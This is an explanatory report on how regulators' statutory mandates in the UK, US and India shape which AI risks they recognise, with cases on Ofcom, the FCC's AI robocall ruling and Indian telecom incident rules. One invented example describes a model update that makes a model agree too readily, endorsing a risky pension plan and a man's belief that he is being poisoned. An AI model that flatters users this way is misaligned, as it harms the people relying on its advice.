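# How existing agency mandates shape what regulators count as AI risk

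## What is an agency's mandate, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

Legislatures created most of the agencies that now oversee artificial intelligence (AI) for other jobs, such as supervising telephone networks, banks, medical devices or the handling of personal data, and the agencies still work under the laws that gave them those jobs. An agency's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks, firms and harms that a statute assigns to it. The agency handles AI in its field under that mandate, so a law written for another purpose may determine what officials treat as an AI risk.

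Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that reads and writes text, and four products use it. A phone company uses it to place and answer calls, a bank offers it to customers as a savings adviser, a clinic puts it on its website as a symptom checker, and the company that made it runs a chat app open to anyone. The model has the same abilities and faults in all four.

A telecoms agency looking at the calling system would ask whether people had agreed to receive automated calls, and whether the number on their screen belonged to the real caller. The financial supervisor would ask whether the savings advice suited the customer, and whether the bank could keep serving people if the model went down for a day. The medical device agency would start from what the seller claims the product does. Software sold for diagnosing illness may be a medical device, so the firm would have to show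 that it works, while a very similar program for general wellbeing tips may fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. The data protection agency would ask whose personal data the model takes in and on what legal ground. It could ask this of all four firms, because they all handle personal data.

### Where a mandate comes from

An agency's mandate comes from statute, which sets out whom the agency may regulate, what it is there to protect, when its powers begin and what it may then do. Officials have to take those terms quite literally. In the February evidence session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an inquiry by British MPs and peers, Andrew Breeze of the communications regulator Ofcom described the checks his staff make under the Online Safety Act. The firm has to be one of three kinds of service: a platform where users share content,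 a search service or a pornography provider. The harm has to be on the Act's list, which covers illegal content and lawful content that harms children. The list does not cover a false but lawful story that someone writes with AI and spreads among adults. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom has no power over such a story because Parliament chose to leave that content out of the Act.

Legislatures rarely write the technical detail of regulation. In the United States, Congress tends to legislate in broad terms and leave the rest to agency rulemaking, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a rule that binds firms, subject to court review. Britain has a similar process. The Data (Use and Access) Act requires the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data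 protection regulator, to write a code on AI and automated decisions. At the February hearing, the ICO's William Malcolm was still waiting for the government department to lay the statutory instrument, a ministerial order with legal force, before the work could go ahead in full.

Ministers also influence how agencies carry out their mandates. Under the Online Safety Act, the Secretary of State can publish strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account. Such priorities affect what an agency does first or assigns most staff to, but they cannot widen the mandate set by statute.

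An agency that steps outside its mandate will probably lose in court, because it has only the powers the legislature gave it. American judges have become stricter about this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves, although they still respect powers that Congress has expressly delegated. The AI Now Institute gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had read the word "device" in its statute to include tests that laboratories develop for their own use. Any agency that reads an old word to cover a new kind of software runs the same legal risk.

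A single agency's reach can differ from statute to statute. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission works with both the Human Rights Act, which binds public bodies, and the Equality Act, which also binds employers and companies that provide services. The commission supported an Uber Eats courier who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software was worse at recognising black faces. It had to rely on the Equality Act because Uber Eats is a private company. If a police force had been using the software, the commission could have relied on both Acts.

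### Sector regulators and rules about AI itself

A sector regulator is responsible for one field of activity, such as telecoms or banking. Ofcom describes itself as one, and Breeze said Ofcom's powers over AI apply where somebody deploys the technology, within the sectors Parliament has given it. A horizontal rule, by contrast, governs AI as such, in every field. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example.

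Data protection law does not fit neatly on either side. Malcolm called the ICO a "whole-economy regulator", with a remit running from model training to health apps on people's phones. But the law governs personal data, whatever the technology. If an AI system causes harm that has nothing to do with personal data, the ICO has no authority over that harm.

Agencies also differ in when they can act. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked the three regulators at the hearing whether any of them could refuse approval to a new AI product. Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said the commission could not. Malcolm said that firms must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that it has no veto. The FDA has much stronger powers over medicines, because a company needs its approval before marketing a drug.

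### Providers, deployers and frontier models

The provider is the company that develops a model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. In the four-product example, the phone company, the bank and the clinic are deployers, and the firm behind the chat app is both provider and deployer. Real cases can be harder to classify. The AI Now Institute points out that if the AI market includes every company that builds an AI system for internal use, then Walmart is an AI company. Many other firms buy a model and adjust it before use, which puts them somewhere between provider and deployer.

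The distinction matters because a sector regulator usually has authority over the deployer. A bank's supervisor, for example, can summon the bank but may have no power to summon the company that trained the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a fault.

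The model in the example is a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which firms can build into many products. The committee uses an older name, "foundation model", and says such a model learns from a very large body of data by self-supervision, predicting parts of the data from other parts without people labelling each item. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

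President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Now Institute observed that this threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so the requirement applied to no existing system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but anyone drafting a new threshold faces the same problem. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) notes that a rule that fits today's leading systems can quickly become outdated, while a broad one may cover businesses that pose much less risk.

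Training largely determines what a frontier model can do. The provider adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on training data, and the same process produces its ability to explain savings accounts, answer chemistry questions and find errors in computer code. A deployer, such as a bank or clinic, can restrict the model with instructions and filters. It can also connect the model to other software or train it further on company documents, which sometimes makes the model much better at a particular job. But most of the model's capability exists before the deployer signs a contract and before a sector regulator has a product to inspect.

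Some uses of AI never involve an outside customer. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models. Burnham read the passage aloud to MPs, according to the transcript that the MP Byrne published the same day (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

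### Giving AI to the regulators that already existed

Most governments have given responsibility for AI to existing agencies. Breeze told the committee that the choice depends on which analogy a government accepts. If AI is like electricity, a government leaves it to the sectors where its effects are strongest. Chakrabarti preferred to compare AI with medicines, an industry that does great good and great damage and has its own regulator in every developed country. Governments that rely on existing agencies are in effect treating AI like electricity, at least for now.

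Britain's policy dates from a March 2023 White Paper, which set out five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no statutory force. According to the law firm Wiggin, ministers put off even a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them until parliamentary time allowed. Existing law still applied in the meantime. One witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that a firm's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression, a century-old method of fitting a line to data. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI, and none deals only with AI.

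The government has wavered since. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers accepted in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. By September 2026 there was still no bill, though a spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

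Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told MPs that international agreement should come before a domestic AI law. The target for that agreement is the G20 summit in November 2027, and the bill has no timetable. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent checks before release as "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*.

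In October, however, the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

In October 2026 the four main digital regulators issued a joint statement that existing law applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In November they published an open letter urging the companies behind such agents to talk to regulators early. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomed the letter but noted that it concentrates on harm to consumers, which is understandable given the regulators' responsibilities. People who send an agent to deal with a public service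 are not the regulators' main concern, and he wanted the government to publish its own position.

The United States also regulates AI through existing agencies. The Federal Trade Commission applies its power over unfair and deceptive practices to AI, the FDA has guidance on AI in medical devices, and other agencies do likewise in their fields. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress against setting up a new regulator to write rules for AI. The White House wanted existing agencies to handle AI in the fields they know, alongside standards that industry takes the lead in writing. The framework would also have federal law override, or preempt, state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and would bar states from regulating AI development. For frontier models, it recommends that national security agencies have enough technical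 skill to understand what the models can do and plan for any dangers, but this would not give those agencies power to make rules for the companies that train the models.

The framework creates no legal obligations and directs no agency to act, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. No federal framework had left committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026), and Congress had still passed none by early December. So agency-by-agency oversight continues partly by default. Some of its supporters wanted it only as a stopgap. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* urged regulators to work out how far their existing powers reached because new legislation, which it considered vital, did not look imminent.

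The first of two claims to test is that mandates systematically change what agencies count as AI risk. If that is right, agencies with different statutes will describe different dangers in the same model, and those differences will correlate more strongly with the statutes than with national politics or staff expertise. The claim fails if agencies with very different mandates identify much the same risks.

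The other claim is that no agency is responsible for some risks of frontier models, because no mandate covers the firm, the harm or the moment when the danger arises. Officials and legislators disagree about this. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a group of MPs listed ten gaps in British safeguards. When the chair of the February hearing asked what the regulators in the room might not cover between them, Breeze answered that nothing immediately came to mind, then mentioned AI chatbots and image generators, some of which are not clearly covered by the online safety rules.

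## How does a mandate change what an agency treats as a risk?

An agency can act on a danger only if its statute supplies four things. The first is an addressee, the person or firm that bears the legal duty. The second is a protected interest, such as privacy or financial stability, that the statute exists to protect. The third is a trigger, the event or condition that activates a duty or power. The fourth is a power the agency can use against the addressee, such as demanding documents, ordering a change or imposing a fine. If any of these is missing, the agency cannot open a case, even if its officials understand the danger well.

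### Following one failure through the four elements

Suppose a company's language model runs a phone company's calling system, a bank's savings adviser, a clinic's symptom checker and the company's own chat app. The company updates the model, and a single training decision makes the new version agree with people too readily. The savings adviser tells a customer that putting a whole pension into one company's shares is a sensible plan, because the customer suggested it. The symptom checker accepts a patient's guess that his chest pain is indigestion. The calling system takes a confused pensioner at her word and sells her a second phone contract. For a month, the chat app encourages a man in his belief that his neighbours are poisoning his water.

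The first difficulty is finding a firm the regulator has authority over. The bank's supervisor may have authority only over the bank, so its letter will be about how the bank chose and tested a supplier, and the supervisor will treat a training error as a weakness in the bank's purchasing. No bank or clinic is responsible for the chat app, so a sector regulator may have nobody to write to.

The same behaviour counts as a different harm depending on the interest an agency protects. For the financial supervisor, the harm is unsuitable advice that could cost a customer money. For the medical device agency, it is a product that does not perform as its seller claimed, if the product counts as a device. The telecoms agency may find that the pensioner had agreed to receive calls and that the number on her screen was genuine. The data protection agency can ask on what legal ground the provider kept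 a month of the man's conversations, but it will have much more trouble addressing the replies that harmed him.

Reporting triggers determine whether agencies learn of a problem in time. When governments reuse existing reporting routes for AI, they tend to keep the triggers designed for other incidents. Suppose banks must report outages and all firms must report leaks of personal data. The new model causes neither an outage nor a leak, so no report is filed. The agencies learn of the failure weeks later from separate complaints, and none of them has a reason to notice that four products changed on the same night.

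The last consideration is what the supervisor has the power to do. It can probably make the bank withdraw the adviser and compensate the customer, but it may be unable to make the provider restore the old version or hand over its test results.

The agencies might end up with one case about bad financial advice, one about a faulty device and a complaint about a phone contract. No file would cover the chat app. The other failures would be recorded under different descriptions, which is harder to spot than a missing case because an agency has acted and closed its file. All the files could be accurate and still omit that a provider had changed how its model handles disagreement.

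### Why officials look at less than the law allows

The four elements set the outer limit of what an agency can deal with, but most agencies do less than that, partly because their attention is selective. James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies develop a settled idea of their central task and put less energy into work that does not fit it. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that any organisation can handle only so much information, so officials watch some indicators closely and neglect others, often until a problem has grown too large to ignore. A bank supervisor, for example, has staff who read capital figures and outage reports every week, but it may have nobody whose job is to notice that a model has become more agreeable.

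*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) argues that an agency tends to do badly on a secondary goal when that goal interferes with its main one and outsiders cannot easily measure it. Its chief example is the US Forest Service, which must by statute manage forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife, and which some observers have accused of putting timber first. In Biber's account, habit and the need to recruit people committed to the main mission can be enough to cause this neglect, even if officials are not lazy and industry does not control the agency.

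AI work looks vulnerable under both of Biber's conditions. Testing a bank's model takes staff away from inspections the supervisor already has to complete, and it is not obvious what unit to use for counting over-agreeable answers.

Agencies also respond to risks to themselves. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its rules. Pressure to be open and accountable exposes the limits of regulation. On this account, regulators respond by describing more and more of their work in terms of risk, partly to defend themselves. An agency that expects blame for an AI failure it cannot prevent has a motive to call the failure another body's responsibility, but after a scandal the same fear may lead it to claim authority over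 the subject.

Other agencies make a difference too. Jurisdictions overlap when several agencies have authority over an activity, and Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, uses the term "underlap" for cases where none does. He observed that the two are closely related in practice, because a statute that leaves it unclear whether two agencies have authority often leaves it unclear whether either does. A legislature may create this uncertainty deliberately, hoping that agencies will compete to build expertise and claim the field. But sharing a task can also reduce effort, since each agency can leave the work to the others.

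Agencies do not always seek more jurisdiction. Gersen found only mixed evidence for empire-building and gave examples of what he called "under-reaching". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, and the FDA said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco. Agencies may avoid a field that is controversial or likely to bring them into conflict with other agencies. Frontier AI is both, so some under-reaching seems likely.

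### How far can an agency stretch an old statute?

Old statutes sometimes acquire new uses. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 banned dumping refuse in American waters where it might obstruct navigation. About seventy years later, officials and courts turned it into a pollution law. Michael Herz, who told the story in a 2015 review for the legal site Jotwell, quoted President Nixon's remark that the Act's "potential for water pollution control has only recently been recognized". The resulting permit scheme was never firmly established, and Congress replaced it two years later with a programme under the Clean Water Act.

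Congress now rarely updates statutes quickly. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) argued that this paralysis leaves agencies with problems of "fit" between the law they have and the world they regulate. One of its examples is a clause that barred the FDA from approving food additives that "induce cancer". Scientists later found at least a minimal cancer risk in many popular additives, and the FDA struggled for years to apply the clause.

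Freeman and Spence drew mainly on environmental and energy law, where they found agencies behaving strategically. Officials weighed the need for a new rule against the chance of losing in court and the views of their political overseers. Agencies sometimes expanded their jurisdiction and sometimes deliberately narrowed it.

The risk of losing in court has grown since then. The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) concerned a provision of the Clean Air Act that the EPA had used only a handful of times since 1970. The provision let the EPA base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the EPA took this to mean measures that made the regulated plant itself run more cleanly. In 2015 the agency read "system" to include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and projected that coal's share of national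 generation could fall from 38% to 27% by 2030.

Six of the nine justices held that Congress had not granted this power. They pointed to the scale of the change and the obscurity of the provision, and called the word "system", without context, "an empty vessel". They also noted that the EPA had admitted electricity transmission was outside its traditional expertise, and that Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme.

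Using a telecoms or medical device statute to license frontier models would have many of the same weaknesses, and the Federal Communications Commission's claim over state AI laws is open to a similar challenge. Congressional inaction may no longer help an agency's case. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach, 2013) argued that courts were more sympathetic to a novel reading of a statute when Congress had shown it could not legislate. The majority in *West Virginia* instead treated Congress's refusal to act as grounds for suspicion. An agency that tried to make up for the lack of a federal AI framework on its own could expect the same suspicion.

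The doctrine applies only to "extraordinary cases", and lower courts must decide which cases qualify. *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, criticized the opinion for giving those courts little guidance. That uncertainty probably makes agencies more cautious than the ruling requires, since their lawyers cannot be sure in advance that a court will consider a new AI rule ordinary.

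Ordinary cases have also become harder since *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference. When Gersen was writing, lawyers still disputed whether that deference covered an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. The 6–2 ruling settled the dispute against the agencies (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*). It rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024), so Congress could in principle change the rule by amending that Act.

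*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) applies the Court's recent decisions to open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and concludes that the federal government has only a narrow path to regulating them.

Under an older British rule, a public body created by statute has only the powers that the statute gives it, plus whatever is reasonably incidental to them. A court can quash a decision that exceeds those powers as *ultra vires*. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that local councils had no power to trade interest-rate swaps. The councils had relied on a general clause in a 1972 Act about things incidental to their functions.

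British judges will extend an old statute to a new technology of the same kind. In *Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords looked at what Parliament had been trying to regulate and held that the 1990 law on human embryos covered embryos made by a cloning technique, although the statutory definition referred to fertilisation. A British regulator can therefore apply its mandate to AI in the field it already regulates with some confidence, but it has little prospect of taking on a new field. Britain has no direct equivalent of the American major questions doctrine, and its courts had no general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which *Loper Bright* ended in the United States. A British government with a working majority can also change the statute, which is much harder to do in Washington.

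### The case for staying narrow

An agency that keeps to its mandate is doing its job. If Ofcom labelled lawful falsehoods aimed at adults an AI risk so that it could regulate them under the Online Safety Act, it would overturn a decision by elected members.

Specialisation also has practical advantages. People who can judge whether a heart monitor works can seldom recognise a mis-sold pension, and firms need to know in advance whose rules apply to them. Computer Weekly reported that regulators at the February hearing preferred a body to coordinate their work over a single super-regulator.

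Freeman and Spence took inaction and overreach equally seriously. If an agency ignores a new problem at the centre of its field, the public may lose protections that are hard to recover. But an agency that exceeds its authority confirms people's worst fears about unaccountable officials.

The argument for narrowness applies to each agency separately. Every agency in the invented case could be right to leave the chat app alone, and the man with the poisoned-water theory would still have no regulator to turn to. Only a legislature can properly close that gap. Ministers could also combine their agencies' separate accounts of AI risk and mistake the combined list for a complete one.

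### Could something else explain the pattern?

An agency may list few AI risks for reasons other than its statute. British regulators put more weight on funding than on the law. Stephenson told the February hearing that the equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its statutory functions. She said this amounted to a 35% cut. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators thought the law on AI discrimination was largely in place, and that limited resources made much of their enforcement reactive. Regulators have an interest in asking for funds, but their explanation is plausible for harms their statutes already cover.

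A larger budget should mainly let an agency bring more of the kinds of cases it already brings. If the equality commission brought more discrimination cases against users of AI after its budget grew, a lack of money had been holding it back. If Ofcom's budget doubled and it still opened no case on lawful misinformation among adults, the constraint was its statute. This test is imperfect because an agency short of money may give up expensive technical investigations first, which would also change the kinds of risk it finds. Comparing agencies with similar budgets and different statutes would help separate the effects of funding and law.

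Growth duties are another possible cause. Smakman and Davies (2024) compared British regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They concluded that giving regulators secondary objectives such as innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety work without much public benefit. This part of a mandate works differently from a missing addressee or trigger. The agency still recognises the danger and has the power to act, but it has a competing reason to wait or to choose a milder remedy.

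Biber's theory suggests that an agency might favour the competing goal even when it is officially secondary, because approvals and investment are easier to count than accidents that never happened. Having to support and restrain the same firms may also confuse staff. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that people in agencies with such conflicts are generally less certain how their work connects to the organisation's goals. Separating the missions can cause coordination failures, and prioritising some goals can lead agencies to neglect others.

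Legislatures usually add growth duties on a known date, so researchers can compare how an agency treats AI risks before and after. If the duty caused a change, the agency should still name the same risks but act on them more leniently or more slowly. If a risk was already missing from the agency's documents before the legislature added the duty, something else must explain its absence.

Political direction is a stronger rival explanation, and the EPA's history supports it. The agency adopted its broad reading of the Clean Air Act in 2015. In 2019, under a new president but the same statute, it decided that the provision had never allowed that reading and replaced its 2015 rule with a plan based on improvements at individual plants. At least, politics can decide which of several readings an agency adopts.

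American presidents may now have more influence over what agencies treat as a risk. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, reported in June that the Court had struck down most of the limits protecting regulatory agencies' independence. If politics is the main influence on how agencies describe AI risk, agencies with very different statutes should change their descriptions together when a new government takes office. If mandates matter more, a telecoms agency should keep describing AI much as telecoms agencies abroad do, and differently from its own country's bank supervisor.

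Industry pressure can look like the effect of a mandate, because a company that wants to avoid regulation will often argue that the agency lacks jurisdiction. Smakman and Davies recommended independent institutions that check one another, partly to stop particular interests from gaining undue influence. Gersen noted that overlapping jurisdiction can help in a similar way, since an interest group has to win over several agencies instead of one.

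Cases where the statute and the industry's interests would lead an agency to different choices best show which of them shaped its decision. If, after heavy lobbying, an agency disregards a costly danger that its statute plainly covers, industry pressure is the likelier cause. A mandate should affect what the agency treats as a risk even where no company objects. In the invented case, the provider might willingly tell regulators about the faulty update, but the bank's supervisor might still be able to record it only as a problem with the bank.

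## How do telecom regulators define AI risk?

Telecom regulators supervise the companies that run phone and internet networks. Their statutes mainly protect network security, the people who receive calls, and competition between operators.

India is a useful place to look for AI problems that existing telecom rules miss, because it has no cross-sector AI law to cover them. It also has more than a billion telecom subscribers and one of the world's fastest rollouts of 5G, which relies on AI to manage traffic and signals. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2026) searched Indian law for a duty to report AI failures in telecom networks. They found duties to report security incidents and personal data breaches, but none to report a network AI model that simply works badly. Agarwal is an official at India's Department of Telecommunications,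 writing in a personal capacity, so the study is partly an insider's case for extending telecom regulation.

### A slow network and three Indian reporting rules

The study's main example comes from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for mobile networks. It concerns beamforming, in which an antenna directs its signal towards particular phones instead of spreading it evenly. In the example, engineers train an AI model to steer the signal using data from a square test area, but most of the data comes from people along one diagonal path. The model passes a test on more data from the same path, but after launch, people elsewhere in the square get a worse connection. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, has described a similar problem. Operators have historically invested more in some areas, so a model trained on their data may run the network well only there,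 often leaving rural and poorer customers with slower service.

Under India's Telecom Cyber Security Rules 2024, operators must report a "security incident", defined as "an event having real or potential risk on telecom cyber security", within six hours. Nobody has attacked the network in the beamforming example, so the operator does not have to report it. Separate 2024 rules for critical telecom infrastructure set the same deadline and also cover only security incidents.

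The second reporting route is to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. Its 2013 rules define a "cyber incident" more broadly, as an event that harms critical services by impairing the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or networks. A whole-network outage caused by a faulty model would count, but Agarwal and Nene argue that a slow connection that still works would not. Their reading is open to some doubt because the definition also mentions events that undermine public confidence, and a network that consistently gave poor districts worse service might well do that. But the rules' list of incidents that must be reported includes scanning of critical systems, compromised information and unauthorised access, and an operator's lawyers could easily conclude that slow service in one district does not belong on it.

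The third trigger is in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which requires firms to report a breach of personal data. The model can slow down an entire district without exposing or corrupting anyone's records, so this duty does not apply either.

All three channels for reporting AI incidents were built for other kinds of incident. In the beamforming case, customers are unlikely to make up for this by complaining, because each sees only a slow connection and cannot compare it with service across town.

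Agarwal and Nene list 22 kinds of AI incident that could happen in telecoms, and 12 of them involve neither a security incident nor a data breach. In one, a model schedules software upgrades at the busiest time of day. In another, a model misjudges which areas to reconnect first after an outage, so people with urgent needs are left waiting. The list is illustrative, and the study does not measure how often such incidents happen in India. Counting them would be hard, because operators have commercial reasons not to disclose them and no legal duty to report them. The evidence that the law has a gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much harm the law fails to cover.

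### A telecom definition of an AI incident

The study proposes a new legal definition to close the gap. A "telecommunications AI incident" would be any event or malfunction involving AI in telecom networks or services, whether malicious or accidental, that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
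- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
- harm to people, property or the environment

The beamforming fault would qualify under the first and third outcomes. The third is so broad that it could cover almost any mistake by a machine-learning system, and operators might flood the regulator with trivial reports. Agarwal and Nene would limit the duty to high-risk incidents, leaving regulators to define "high-risk". They also recommend legal protection for firms that report in good faith, and would add fairness and robustness to the tests that network equipment must pass before sale. These tests now focus on electromagnetic interference, safety and conventional security.

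A law covering all sectors would not necessarily solve the problem. The EU's AI Act requires a report when an AI system causes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and the study points out that a gradual decline in service would not reach that threshold. A telecom specialist can see why a modest, lasting loss of quality matters, but the proposed definition applies only to telecom. It would not cover the same biased model if it helped a bank choose its customers.

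### Have the Indian rules changed?

India's 22 October 2025 amendments to the Telecom Cyber Security Rules deal with fraud. They create a platform for checking that a mobile number belongs to the person using it, and require dealers in second-hand phones to check each device against a list of stolen and blocked ones (Department of Telecommunications, 2025). They also give the government a way to obtain data from businesses that use phone numbers to identify customers. SCC Online's *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025* lists the term for these businesses among the new definitions.

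The department's summary of the amendment does not mention AI incidents. The third change extends a telecom rule to banks and online shops to deal with fraud, a danger the rules already recognised. The government did not add a trigger for networks that treat customers unfairly. India also finalised its data protection rules in November 2025, but the Act itself sets the trigger for reporting a breach, so the beamforming fault would still not qualify.

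The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is drafting a common format for recording AI incidents in cable networks, including degraded service and bias. India's telecom department submitted a revised draft in June 2026 (ITU, 2026). A common format would make incident reports easier to compare, but it would not require Indian operators to file them.

### How an AI voice became "artificial" in American law

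In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The call suggested that they skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for the general election.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms and broadcasting, applied an existing law to AI-generated voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. This was a modest legal step, because the FCC did not have to stretch the word far and the Act had always covered telephone calls.

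The ruling also kept the 1991 Act's focus on whether people agreed to receive such calls. Compliance can therefore depend on whether the recipient consented to an AI call, regardless of whether the call is truthful. The ruling would not apply to a live human caller who told the same lie about the primary, because the call would not use an artificial voice. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million under a separate law against disguising the number a call comes from.

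A second FCC proposal from 2024 had similar limits. It would have required radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an advertisement contained AI-generated material, and to tell the audience if it did. As the law firm Pillsbury explained, the duties would have fallen on broadcasters. The same advertisement on a social media site would not have needed an FCC label.

By autumn 2026 the commission was considering whether to relax the consent rule. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, had petitioned for a waiver that would let political organisations use artificial or prerecorded voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. The group argued that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech, and that the calls would help campaigns reach voters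 in more languages. The FCC invited public comments and could have ruled as early as late October. It is unclear whether it ruled before the November election.

Opponents mostly worried about deception. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, said the waiver would create "a huge opportunity for abuse" just before the vote. Deceptive political robocalls had led to large fines under the 1991 Act in past elections, so the consent rule also protected voters from false messages. Although the petition is formally about consent, lifting the rule for political calls would remove that protection, leaving some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters.

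### When state AI laws become the obstacle

In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wireline networks, the cables that carry phone and internet traffic. In paragraph 53 of its notice, it asked whether state or local laws that limit uses of AI might be "effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services". It also raised the preemption of state AI laws in a parallel proceeding on wireless networks. In these documents, the danger the FCC asked about was state regulation of AI.

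Under section 253(a) of the Communications Act, a state or local law may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service. Congress added the section in 1996 to open local phone markets to competition. The argument for applying it to AI is that carriers now use AI to run their networks, so a law that restricts AI could stop them from providing service. In its comments to the FCC, the US Chamber of Commerce listed network management, troubleshooting and customer service as uses of AI. INCOMPAS, a trade association, added spam detection, call routing and staff management.

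In the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia pointed out that neither the FCC nor the companies supporting preemption had defined AI. They argued that if the term includes the software that recommends films and ranks products in online shops, the FCC would be claiming power over state laws across the whole economy. Under the FCC's theory, they said, the commission could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically files a brief full of invented citations.

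The attorneys general's main legal objection depends on two definitions in the Act. "Telecommunications" means carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it. An "information service" lets people create, store, process or retrieve information through telecommunications. A chatbot clearly fits the second definition. The attorneys general argued that the FCC has no authority to regulate information services. They cited *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate.

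The attorneys general also disputed that state AI laws obstruct anyone. Courts have required evidence that a law actually or effectively prohibits service, not just that it might. The state laws in question cover matters such as deepfakes, rent-setting software and telling consumers when they are talking to a machine, and none of them keeps a phone company out of a market. The attorneys general added that Congress had not clearly given the FCC such a large power. The Supreme Court's recent limits on broad readings of old statutes strengthen that objection.

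The FCC might have a better case against a much narrower law. If a state required a person to approve every decision by network software to reroute traffic, a carrier could perhaps show that the rule made service impractical. That would justify preempting one unusual law, but in paragraph 53 the FCC asked about state and local limits on AI in general, and section 253 is a weak basis for preempting those.

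The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed objections in both proceedings. Comments on the wireline inquiry closed on 17 December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission inquiry into state and local requirements* lists them as still being processed.

### The FCC and a disclosure standard for AI models

On 11 December 2025, while the inquiry was open, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge or preempt state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order required the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The next day, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission would start a proceeding on the standard (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

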